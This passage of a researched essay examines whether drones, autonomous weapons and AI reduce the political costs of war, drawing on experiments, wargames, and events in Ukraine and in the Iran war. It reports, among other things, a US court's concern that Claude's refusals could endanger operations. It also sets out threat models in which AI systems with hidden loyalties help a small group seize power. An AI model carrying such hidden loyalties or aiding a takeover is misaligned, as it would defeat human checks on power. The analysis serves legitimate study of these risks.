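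The small number of deaths may still have helped Trump. Reagan left Lebanon within months of losing 241 servicemen in one morning. Trump lost 23 over eight months, in a war that far more people opposed, and a handful of Republican senators kept it going. Those senators had to answer to voters angry about fuel but to very few bereaved families. Two cases can't prove that this made the difference, since Reagan had other reasons to leave. But the comparison fits the evidence that local deaths lead legislators to desert a president, and it would mean that low losses can give a government more time without increasing its public support.

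Public opinion may also have limited how Trump fought. He ruled out ground troops, which around two-thirds of Americans opposed in most polls, and after April he relied more on the blockade than on bombing. Trump himself says he held back because friendly governments in the Middle East asked him to.

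## Do people and officials choose force more readily when machines take the risk?

Americans are somewhat more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops, but the difference is modest, and one set of experiments found none. Military officers react far more mildly when an enemy shoots down a drone than when it shoots down a crewed aircraft. These findings come from survey experiments and wargames, in which researchers change the weapon and keep everything else the same. The Iran war and the Venezuela raid don't allow that comparison, because each differed from earlier conflicts in many ways.

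The drone experiments all date from before 2025 and concern the remotely piloted aircraft of their time, whose human operators chose the targets. Studies of autonomous weapons are mostly newer, and they usually measure whether people accept the weapons rather than whether the weapons would make them more willing to go to war.

### Drones, pilots and ground troops

Polls suggest that people support force more when machines deliver it. Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) cites CBS/New York Times polls from 2014, when the militant group Islamic State had just seized much of northern Iraq. In June, 56 percent of Americans favoured drone strikes against the group and 43 percent favoured strikes by crewed aircraft. In September, 39 percent favoured sending ground troops. The polls don't show why people preferred drones. They may have wanted to protect pilots, or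 thought drones were more accurate.

Walsh and Schulzke studied this question with a survey experiment on 1,000 American adults, a sample that matched the national population. Respondents imagined they were the secretary of defense and compared two planned attacks at a time. Each plan specified the attacker (a drone, an aircraft with a crew of two, or ground troops in armoured vehicles), the target, the aim, the chance of success, the likelihood of civilian casualties, and the view of an international body. A computer chose every detail at random. Each person judged five pairs, which gave 10,000 judgements of individual plans.

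Respondents were less likely to choose an attack that used ground troops. They chose crewed aircraft almost as often as drones, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Replacing ground troops with drones improved a plan's appeal about as much as changing its aim from protecting Persian Gulf oil shipments to denying al-Qaeda a safe haven. A better chance of success or a lower risk to civilians mattered at least as much. Republicans rated the average attack 4.7 out of 7 and Democrats 3.9, but both preferred drones to ground troops.

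This design is better at measuring which attack people prefer than at measuring whether they want any attack. Respondents who disliked both plans still had to pick one, so they could have chosen the drone only because they disliked it less.

Walsh and Schulzke left friendly casualties out of the plans because every drone strike would have shown zero, and people might have ignored everything else. When asked afterwards, respondents expected far fewer casualties from drones than from either ground troops or crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke infer that the public cares more about the pilot's safety than the drone's accuracy. If so, it is odd that respondents clearly preferred drones only to ground troops, and not to crewed aircraft. Perhaps the risk to two airmen was too small to matter, or perhaps people dislike ground troops for other reasons, such as the fear of a long occupation. In a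 later experiment on a national sample, respondents supported drones more than either alternative, partly because of the lower risk to soldiers. Walsh and Schulzke call that increase in support fairly small.

Respondents may also picture a different conflict when they read about a planned drone strike than when they read about a planned ground raid, because governments may choose drones where ground forces would be in particular danger. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the earlier design in three experiments but led respondents to believe that the weather had decided whether drones or ground troops would go. Support for the attack was the same either way.

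This is the strongest evidence against the idea that drones make the public more willing to fight, since people who read about ground troops could still work out that soldiers might die, but it isn't conclusive. If the weather was the only reason to choose one option over the other, respondents may have assumed that commanders considered the ground raid reasonably safe. An experiment can also easily miss an effect as small as the original one.

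Walsh and Schulzke found that respondents still hesitated to support military action when drones were available. This is evidence against a moral hazard that some critics fear, like the one Caverley describes, in which the public supports hopeless wars because it would lose so little if they failed. Respondents therefore seem to weigh more than friendly deaths and the chance of victory. They may also care about failure itself, money or the people being attacked.

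The evidence on civilian casualties supports the last of these. In one experiment, Walsh and Schulzke described the same attack and outcome to everyone but led some people to expect fewer civilian deaths. Those people felt more regret about the deaths, had more sympathy for the victims' families and were less satisfied with the attack. The effect was weaker when a crewed aircraft carried out the strike. In another experiment, support fell when an attack put civilians in danger unnecessarily, even if the target directly threatened the United States. A government that advertises the precision of its drones may therefore face more criticism for each civilian they kill, which would strengthen Merom's moral objection.

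### Officers and presidents

In experiments for his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked military officers and members of the public whether they would support starting a military operation and why. He concludes that drones lower the political barriers to using force in a crisis between states, mainly because they remove the risk of friendly casualties and the trouble that follows at home. If officers share this view, drones could affect which plans reach a leader as well as how voters react to them.

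American presidents also seem more likely to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2017 study by the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider for this finding. But Macdonald and Schneider surveyed troops who direct air strikes from the ground, and many of them wanted a pilot overhead when their own side was under fire.

A president who prefers drones does not necessarily use force more often, because a drone may replace a jet he would have sent anyway. The campaign in Pakistan suggests that drones did more than replace jets. Walsh and Schulzke report that the United States carried out four drone strikes there in 2007 and about 120 in 2010, in a country where it was not officially at war. But we cannot know whether, without drones, the presidents would have sent crewed aircraft, commandos or nobody.

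### When the enemy shoots one down

After a government starts an operation, the enemy may shoot back, and the government then has to decide how to respond. Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied this decision in *Wargame of Drones* by playing the same crisis several times with different aircraft.

He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as a planning cell in an American air operations centre. In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional American ally, has a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia, whose forces shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane in Dakastani airspace. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a similar plane whose crew of four all died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response, while note-takers recorded the discussion.

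| What the teams did or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to recover wreckage or bodies | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken the enemy's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish the enemy | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about setting off a wider conflict | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

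The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border, because they thought doing nothing would invite further attacks. But they regarded the drone as replaceable and joked about the lack of survivors to bury. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost a crew talked about what the country owed its dead, and two planned to send troops into Katunia for the bodies, although they knew this could widen the conflict.

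Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of plane made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three were exactly the teams with the crewed plane would be 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers brought the pilot home alive. The officers therefore weren't reacting only to deaths, and they seem to have regarded an attack on a person as a different kind of act from an attack on a machine.

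Real incidents have been less consistent. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States answered with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. But in 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people, and President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but never attacked. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams that lost a crew would have done more than Nixon did. His players were military planners, and an elected leader may worry more about the domestic consequences of a strike.

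### Easier to start, slower to escalate

Drones can lead governments to start more operations while making each one less likely to escalate. Whether the overall risk of escalation rises or falls depends on how many extra operations governments start.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a government flies 20 crewed missions over disputed territory. Its rival shoots down one in ten, and the government answers 80 percent of the losses with strikes. That makes two losses and, on average, 1.6 rounds of strikes. With drones, the government flies 60 missions. The rival shoots down one in five because it expects a milder response, and the government answers only 10 percent of the losses with strikes. That makes 12 losses and, on average, 1.2 rounds of strikes. In this example each drone mission is a quarter as likely as a crewed one to lead to strikes, so drones lead to more strikes only if the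 government flies more than four times as often, which means more than 80 missions.

The example's higher rate of shootdowns is based on another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which players could be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. Retaliation could also become more frequent over time. He expects repeated losses to provoke a stronger response if they seriously weaken a state's ability to operate, and he expects states with small drone fleets to reach that point sooner.

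Lin-Greenberg's games are about crises between states, but they complicate the usual account of casualty aversion. Friendly deaths gave officers in the games a reason to strike harder, whereas in the wars that Mueller and Gartner studied they gave the public a reason to leave. Both can happen in the same war, since the first loss may produce anger and the thousandth doubt. A government that fights with drones has less reason to escalate and less reason to stop, which would tend to produce long campaigns at a low level of violence. The 14 years of strikes in Pakistan fit this pattern, although the weakness of the enemy may explain them just as well.

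### Removing the human decision as well

The public may react differently to an autonomous weapon, which replaces the person who decides whom to attack as well as the pilot.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023, uses game theory to model major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, making the war cheaper, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each is marginal. The United States could counter them by improving its own chances in such a war and making its mobilisation cheaper, so that an attacker would take its promise to defend the third country seriously.

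The three effects correspond to a higher p, a lower M and a higher V in the inequality p × V > M + w × D. All three could apply to a government that attaches no weight to its soldiers' deaths. That helps reconcile the model with the other main result, that robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention. Moral arguments changed support the most. Russians may have answered cautiously, as they may in any survey in a police state. But robots' lack of effect also makes sense if most respondents didn't expect to fight, because a robot would then replace a volunteer, a prisoner or a foreigner.

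If robots prevented every friendly death, the effect on a leader's willingness to attack would depend on how much those deaths had mattered to that leader. In the earlier example of two leaders considering the same war, the one who gave deaths more weight needed a 70 percent chance of success to attack, and the other needed 30 percent. Without friendly deaths, both would need only 20 percent. Autonomous forces would therefore lower the threshold for attacking most for accountable leaders, who give deaths more weight.

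That assumes the public accepts the weapons. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support was lower for lethal uses than for others, and fell as the machine took over more of the decision. In every country, the fully autonomous lethal system had the least support.

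However, people who object in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were not much more hostile than others to military AI as a whole. Their objection mattered mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. The best predictor of support across the six uses was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues expected. These respondents may think it would be too risky for their country to leave a dangerous technology to its rivals. These are correlations from a single survey, so they can't show that a good experience with a chatbot would make anyone more willing to accept an armed robot.

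The survey also describes a defensive system and gives no information on whether it would save soldiers' lives or help start a war. A respondent might dislike the weapon but still prefer it to sending a relative to fight, or accept it for defence but not for an attack abroad.

### How firm is the opposition?

Earlier polls also found majorities against autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes, cites a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in which about 55 percent of American adults opposed them, and international Ipsos polls in which about 61 percent of respondents did. These polls usually asked about the weapons without describing a situation, so some respondents may have been objecting to war in general.

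Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the research on conscription, found in an experiment that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when they were more useful to the military than the alternatives. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that he had led respondents to think about usefulness and disregard morality. She argued that by leaving out civilian harm and moral concerns, he had measured when people abandon their moral views rather than what those views are. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz described her survey as the starting point for his own work and welcomed the debate.

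Carpenter has a good point about what the public's conscience is. But a government deciding whether it can use such weapons has more reason to care about the conditions under which people drop their objections, because the government will describe the weapon, probably as useful.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports an experiment in which 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a counterinsurgency operation with a United Nations mandate. Respondents were at first substantially averse to the autonomous drone, but support shifted quickly and significantly towards it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that military commanders would take responsibility for mistakes made no detectable difference. There was only limited evidence that people opposed autonomous weapons because they thought killing by machine violated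 human dignity.

This would encourage a government that wants to use autonomous weapons, but the story presented the low error rate as fact. In a real war, citizens would have to take the government's word for it while hearing about mistakes from other sources. *Algorithmic Aversion?* also cites psychological research showing that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, so one widely reported massacre could undo the advantage.

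Some opponents will be harder to persuade than others. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that the stability of a person's attitude depends on moral conviction and on whether the person is concerned about what the weapon is or what it does. People who fear malfunctions have a reason to change their minds when a weapon becomes more accurate, but people who think a machine should never decide to kill do not. In a draft of the paper, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) suggested that doubts about whether a new weapon would work might influence public attitudes as much as moral qualms. If so, a good part of the present opposition could fade once armies had used the weapons successfully.

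*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 note on a cross-national experiment, points out that almost all earlier experiments used American respondents and often made the target a terrorist, which may artificially raise approval of autonomous weapons. Few people object to a weapon that reliably kills only terrorists, but approval might be lower if the target were a conscript in another country's army.

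### What a scenario can't show about a long war

Respondents in these experiments read a few paragraphs and answer within minutes, but the effect of drones on public support may shrink or grow over a three-year war. At the start, having no casualties may make little difference because the public expects few anyway. After two years it may make a great deal of difference, because there would be none of the steady local deaths that turned towns and members of Congress against the Iraq war. An experiment on a single attack would miss this change. It would also miss the opposite possibility, suggested by the Iran war, that a public tired of high prices and shifting aims turns against a war with hardly any deaths on its own side.

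People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. The Iraq surveys suggest that many people who name a limit on acceptable deaths raise that limit once a war reaches it. Someone who says she would never support a war fought by autonomous weapons may similarly come to accept one, particularly if her party started it. Experiments also usually leave out the arguments politicians make during a real war about whether the weapons work and whether the war is worth fighting. If Berinsky is right that people mostly follow leaders they trust, opinion measured before those leaders have spoken is a poor guide to opinion during a war.

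Wargames have similar limits. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, warns that they can't predict how a real crisis will unfold. His players had half an hour, dealt with one shootdown and faced no consequences for bad decisions. They didn't lose a drone every week, have to explain the cost to Congress or have to decide after two years whether to continue the mission.

The experiments also start with a plan that somebody has already proposed. A government that has had autonomous forces for ten years may see plans that no officer would have drawn up if they had required soldiers. If drones make officers more willing to start operations, as Lin-Greenberg argues, autonomous forces could have their largest effect on which operations planners propose, before pollsters ask the public about them.

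## Does the need for willing soldiers restrain leaders, and would machines remove it?

People can refuse to fight by not enlisting, by deserting or hanging back once in uniform, or by disobeying orders they think unlawful. In wars of choice, a shortage of recruits has mostly made the war more expensive. Desertion has weakened armies but has rarely stopped a war by itself, and disobedience on principle has been rare. Autonomous weapons would make a government less vulnerable to all three kinds of refusal, though the people who build and run the weapons could also refuse.

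### Enlisting

The US Army recruited about 73,000 people in 2005, when the war in Iraq was going badly, against a goal of 80,000. It then raised bonuses, accepted older recruits and overlooked more criminal records, and it met the same goal in each of the next two years. It also kept soldiers in uniform after their contracts ended, a practice called stop-loss, which affected at least 145,000 people between 2001 and 2009. Russia has also found recruits for its war in Ukraine by paying them.

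During the Vietnam War, reluctant recruits constrained the government even less because it had a draft. Lawrence Baskir and William Strauss estimated in *Chance and Circumstance* (1978) that about 210,000 men were accused of draft offences and that courts convicted fewer than 9,000 of them. The army still drafted nearly 1.9 million men.

A shortage of volunteers therefore mainly raises the material cost M in the inequality p × V > M + w × D. The higher cost can still restrain leaders, but a rich government can usually afford it.

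### Fighting

The US Army late in the Vietnam War is the best-known example of soldiers who stopped cooperating. Its desertion rate rose from about 15 per 1,000 soldiers in 1966 to about 73 in 1971. Recorded attacks with grenades and other explosives on officers and sergeants rose from 96 in 1969 to 209 in 1970. In August 1969 an infantry company that had spent days trying to reach a crashed helicopter refused an order to advance again, although a sergeant persuaded the men to go within about an hour. Other units deliberately avoided the enemy while on patrol.

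Mack's account, in which senior officers wanted to leave before morale collapsed completely, suggests that this indiscipline helped end the war. But it was probably not a leading cause, because Nixon began withdrawing troops in mid-1969, two years before desertion peaked. By then, annual American deaths in Vietnam had fallen to 2,414, a seventh of the 1968 figure. If danger had been the main cause of desertion, it should have peaked earlier. Many soldiers probably refused to risk dying in a war that their government had already decided to leave, though their refusal may also have sped up the withdrawal.

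Israel's experience also suggests that soldiers' willingness to serve depends on what they think the war is for. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, more reservists reported for duty than the army had called up. By 2025, when the aims of the war in Gaza were in dispute, Israeli media estimates of turnout ranged from 60 to 85 percent. Few reservists refused openly. In September 2025, as the army was calling up about 60,000 of them for an assault on Gaza City, a group of just over 300 announced that they would not serve. Many more stayed away quietly, citing their health, jobs or families, but the army still carried out the assault.

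But soldiers also desert when their country's survival is at stake. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for two million men who had avoided mobilisation. Many of the soldiers had been fighting since 2022 with no date for going home. Russia, for which this is a war of choice, has the same problem on a smaller recorded scale. By the middle of 2025, the news site Mediazona had counted more than 20,000 criminal cases against Russian soldiers for absence, desertion or refusing orders. That count leaves out the many men whose commanders sent them back to the front instead. Soldiers' willingness to fight seems to depend on exhaustion as well as the cause, though neither army had stopped fighting. Ukraine has made up for some of its missing infantry with drones, so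 machines are already doing some of the work of soldiers who are unwilling to serve.

### Armies that treat their soldiers unequally

Lyall argues in *Divided Armies* (2020) that soldiers are less willing to fight for a state that mistreats people like them. He and his team collected data on 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 and scored each army for what he calls military inequality. Each ethnic group in the army gets a 0 if the state treats its members as full citizens, 0.5 if it discriminates against them, and 1 if it has used violence against them as a group. The army's score is the average, weighted by each group's share of the soldiers. An army with 60 percent of its soldiers from a group treated as full citizens, 30 percent from a group that suffers discrimination and 10 percent from one that the state has violently repressed would score 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25.

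Lyall found that armies with higher inequality scores did worse in battle. They lost more soldiers for each enemy they killed, suffered more mass desertion and defection, and more often posted units behind their own lines to shoot men who ran away. Commanders who don't trust their soldiers also avoid complicated tactics that would give the soldiers a chance to escape. Because he measured inequality before each war began, the defeats can't have caused it. But a weak state might both repress minorities and fight badly, and statistical controls can only partly rule out that explanation.

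His data leave out most wars against insurgents, but his argument that injustice at home weakens an army matters for wars of choice. A state that has persecuted a fifth of its population can't safely put those people in its army. If machines did the fighting, it could exclude or mistreat them without weakening its forces.

### Disobeying orders

The French conscripts in Algeria are the strongest case of soldiers deciding an outcome by disobedience. On 22 April 1961 four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from negotiating independence. The next evening de Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding any soldier to obey them, and conscripts heard it on their transistor radios. Many stayed in barracks, obstructed rebel officers or cut off their communications. Air force crews flew transport planes to France to keep them from the rebels. The revolt collapsed within four days.

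But the conscripts had the head of state on their side, and most of them wanted to go home. It is much harder to disobey a government's own orders. General Jacques de Bollardière asked to give up his command in Algeria in 1957 because of the army's use of torture, and the army sentenced him to 60 days' confinement. Hardly any other senior officers followed him. The historian Tramor Quemeneur counts about 12,000 Frenchmen who refused to serve, deserted or became conscientious objectors during the war, equal to roughly 1 percent of the number of conscripts sent.

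Soldiers have also obeyed orders that were plainly criminal. At My Lai in March 1968, American troops killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. A few men refused to shoot, and a helicopter crew landed to protect some of the villagers, but most of the unit took part or looked on.

A soldier's legal right to refuse is also narrow. American law requires soldiers to disobey an order to kill prisoners, but it doesn't let them refuse to fight because they think the war itself is illegal. Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the invasion was illegal. The army court-martialled him, and the judge did not let him make that argument. The case ended in a mistrial, and the army later discharged him.

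### Opposing a war and still fighting it

Soldiers can dislike a war and still carry it out. Responsible Statecraft's *Plurality of active-duty service members oppose Iran war* (2026) reports a September poll by Change Research for Common Defense, a veteran-led group that backs progressive policies and endorses Democrats. Among 156 people then serving, 48 percent opposed using the military in the Iran war, 16 points more than supported it. Immediate family members opposed it by 38 points, while veterans supported it by 53 percent to 44.

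With 156 respondents, sampling error alone could move a 16-point margin by about 14 points either way. The poll is therefore weak evidence that a plurality of the forces opposed the war. The sponsor's politics are another reason for caution, although 47 percent of all respondents called themselves Republicans. Even if the result is right, sailors were still enforcing the blockade of Iran's ports in December.

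Military discipline, pay, loyalty to comrades and the threat of prison keep soldiers fighting for years in wars they would not have chosen. American volunteers fought in Afghanistan for almost twenty years, and for most of that time the public had lost interest or turned against the war. Portuguese conscripts fought in Africa for thirteen years before officers overthrew the dictatorship that had sent them. The need for willing soldiers therefore rarely prevents a war. It restrains leaders most when a war has gone on for years or when an order is so extreme that many soldiers refuse it together.

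### The argument that machines would remove the restraint

People who worry about autonomous forces mostly have those extreme orders in mind. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that anyone who seizes power has needed many others to cooperate, and argue that AI could remove this need. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him alone, or someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state. A small group might also have sole access to AI powerful enough to plan a coup or break into an opponent's weapons.

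Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about repression and conquest in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the need for people to carry out orders has limited autocrats, because people are often unwilling to be inhumane beyond a certain point. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He still supports arming democracies with AI, and he thinks autonomous weapons have legitimate uses, such as defending Ukraine or Taiwan.

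Refusals are more likely to stop an order that needs many people than one that needs few. If an order needs 50 people, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it, the chance that everyone complies is 0.9^50, or about half of one percent. If it needs only five people, the chance is 59 percent. Commanders can replace people who refuse, and people's decisions influence each other, so the actual difference could be smaller or larger.

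Both arguments apply most clearly to the use of force at home, where soldiers may have to act against their fellow citizens. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, when several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. The president had declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers got in and voted to end it. Machines that only followed instructions would not have refused, so lawmakers would not have had that chance.

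For wars abroad, more ordinary kinds of reluctance probably matter more. Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer who has fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, argues in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* (2024) that human units usually surrender or withdraw long before they lose the physical means to fight. Attacks stall because people are tired, frightened or busy evacuating the wounded. Autonomous units would keep going until they ran out of fuel, ammunition or machines. He also expects that states could keep small wars going for longer, since nobody is likely to protest to bring "our machines" home.

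If he is right, machines would affect the inequality partly through p, the government's chance of success. In a long war fought by people, p can fall as soldiers lose the will to fight, even if the enemy gets no stronger. In the earlier example, a government that gave each death little weight quit once p fell below 30 percent. A government with machines might reach that point much later or never, because its army would not lose the will to fight. But a machine army can also fail for other reasons, such as jamming or a shortage of parts.

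### The people machines still need

A military still needs the consent of its people when they work far from the fighting. In 2015 the US Air Force was training about 180 drone pilots a year and losing about 240, largely because of long hours and stress. It cut its daily drone flights from 65 to 60, although demand for them was rising. The pilots faced no enemy fire and had not organized a protest, but enough of them left when their contracts allowed it that the Air Force flew fewer missions.

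Autonomous weapons would need fewer operators, but people would still have to make the chips and explosives, repair the machines, choose their targets and update their software. Some people have refused such work. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Other companies took over the work, and the programme grew into the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir now runs. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

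One company can withhold something that a whole army depends on, while a single deserter usually has little effect. But a government can switch to a rival company much faster than it can train a new army, and without sending anyone to prison. Suppliers can therefore restrain a government only if they have no willing competitor, or if enough of them refuse together.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

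The Pentagon has been in such a dispute with Anthropic since the start of 2026. It had used Claude, the company's AI model, in military operations since 2024. In January it asked to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to authorise mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

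On 27 February and 3 March President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. The Pentagon made a replacement deal with OpenAI on 27 February, and within days the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could build them into weapons.

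The dispute did not interrupt the war with Iran, which began the next day. It showed that a government can punish an unwilling supplier and find a willing one in a day. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that American forces relied on Claude for intelligence assessments and strike planning within hours of the ban, because it was built into the Maven system. Anthropic had not objected to those uses, and it said it would hold out against autonomous weapons only until its models could be trusted not to hit civilians or friendly soldiers. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if a company tried to stop an operation under way.

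Anthropic challenged the punishment in two courts, under a different law in each. In August the California judge ruled for the company and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one. The law in that case defines supply chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that it doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intent.

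The appeals court's reasoning bears on whether a military can use machines that refuse. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that soldiers could die if the model refused during a battle, and the majority found the fear reasonable. The majority also concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited.

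Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now the California injunction blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts.

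Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, defended the government's position by saying that control of operations belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company". He has a point about accountability, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company who decides which weapons their country may have. Amodei himself includes AI companies among the actors whose power worries him. Soldiers aren't elected either, and countries have benefited when some of them refused orders. But a soldier refuses only to do something himself, while a dominant supplier could refuse on behalf of the whole army.

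### Building machines that refuse

One response to the loss of soldiers' judgment is to build some of it into the machines. Forethought supports what legal scholars call law-following AI, which means training government AI systems to obey the law as well as their instructions. It suggests that these systems should, at a minimum, not help anyone undermine the constitutional order. It also suggests rules that would keep more people involved, such as limiting how much autonomous force one person may command, requiring several people to approve its use, and using software to confine weapons to a particular area. A Pentagon directive is now the only rule governing American autonomous weapons, and the government could withdraw it at any time.

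Forethought admits that hard questions remain open, including which laws the systems should follow and how they would decide that an order probably breaks one. A system has only the information its sensors and users supply. A commander who wanted to attack a village could label it an enemy base, and a soldier on the spot might see children that the system's sensors missed. If designers make the system check orders strictly enough to catch such lies, it will also refuse some lawful orders, possibly in the middle of a battle. The appeals court accepted that danger as a reason to exclude Claude. Unless Congress requires the military to buy systems that can refuse, the ruling gives suppliers a reason to make theirs as obedient as possible.

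Even a system that followed the law perfectly would replace only part of the restraint that soldiers place on leaders. It might refuse to take part in a massacre or a coup, but it would keep fighting a lawful war that had dragged on for ten years without success. Most of the American soldiers who deserted or avoided the enemy in Vietnam did so, without making a legal argument, because they were afraid or exhausted or no longer saw the point, and nobody has proposed building a weapon that would stop fighting for those reasons.

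## Which costs of war would remain if machines did most of the fighting?

A government whose machines did most of the fighting would still have to pay for them, answer for the civilians they killed and defend its own territory against retaliation. It would probably lose some soldiers too. Ukraine has gone further than almost any other country in replacing soldiers with machines, and thousands of its soldiers still die or are wounded every month.

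### What machines do in Ukraine

Ukraine uses its ground robots mostly for supply and evacuation. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that the army's combat data system recorded 7,511 of these missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one assault brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. This work is very dangerous for people because drones watch the last few kilometres to the front. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. The army lost six robots trying to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive.

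Armed robots have had some successes. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites Ukrainian officers who said that one robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025. Someone operated it remotely, and it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. According to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026), President Zelensky announced in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, and National Guard troops cleared another the same way in May.

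Larger robot attacks are harder to carry out. In the autumn Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them. Few commanders could dismiss the defeat of 28 soldiers, but Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks this defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed.

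Most ground robots are remotely piloted, but some flying weapons need less human control. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the Hornet, an attack drone that costs about $6,000 and has a range of up to 150 kilometres. It uses AI to find targets in its video feed, recognise decoys and steer itself in the last phase of flight, so it doesn't need a satellite link that Russia could jam. If no operator approves the target, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon.

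### Why people still die there

CSIS estimates that 400,000 to 450,000 Russian soldiers and 125,000 to 150,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died by June 2026. In the first half of the year, Russia had 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers killed, wounded or missing each month. It lost nearly eight soldiers for every Ukrainian soldier lost, up from two or three for much of the war, and CSIS attributes much of the increase to Ukraine's drones. If these estimates are right, Ukraine was still losing about 4,000 soldiers a month.

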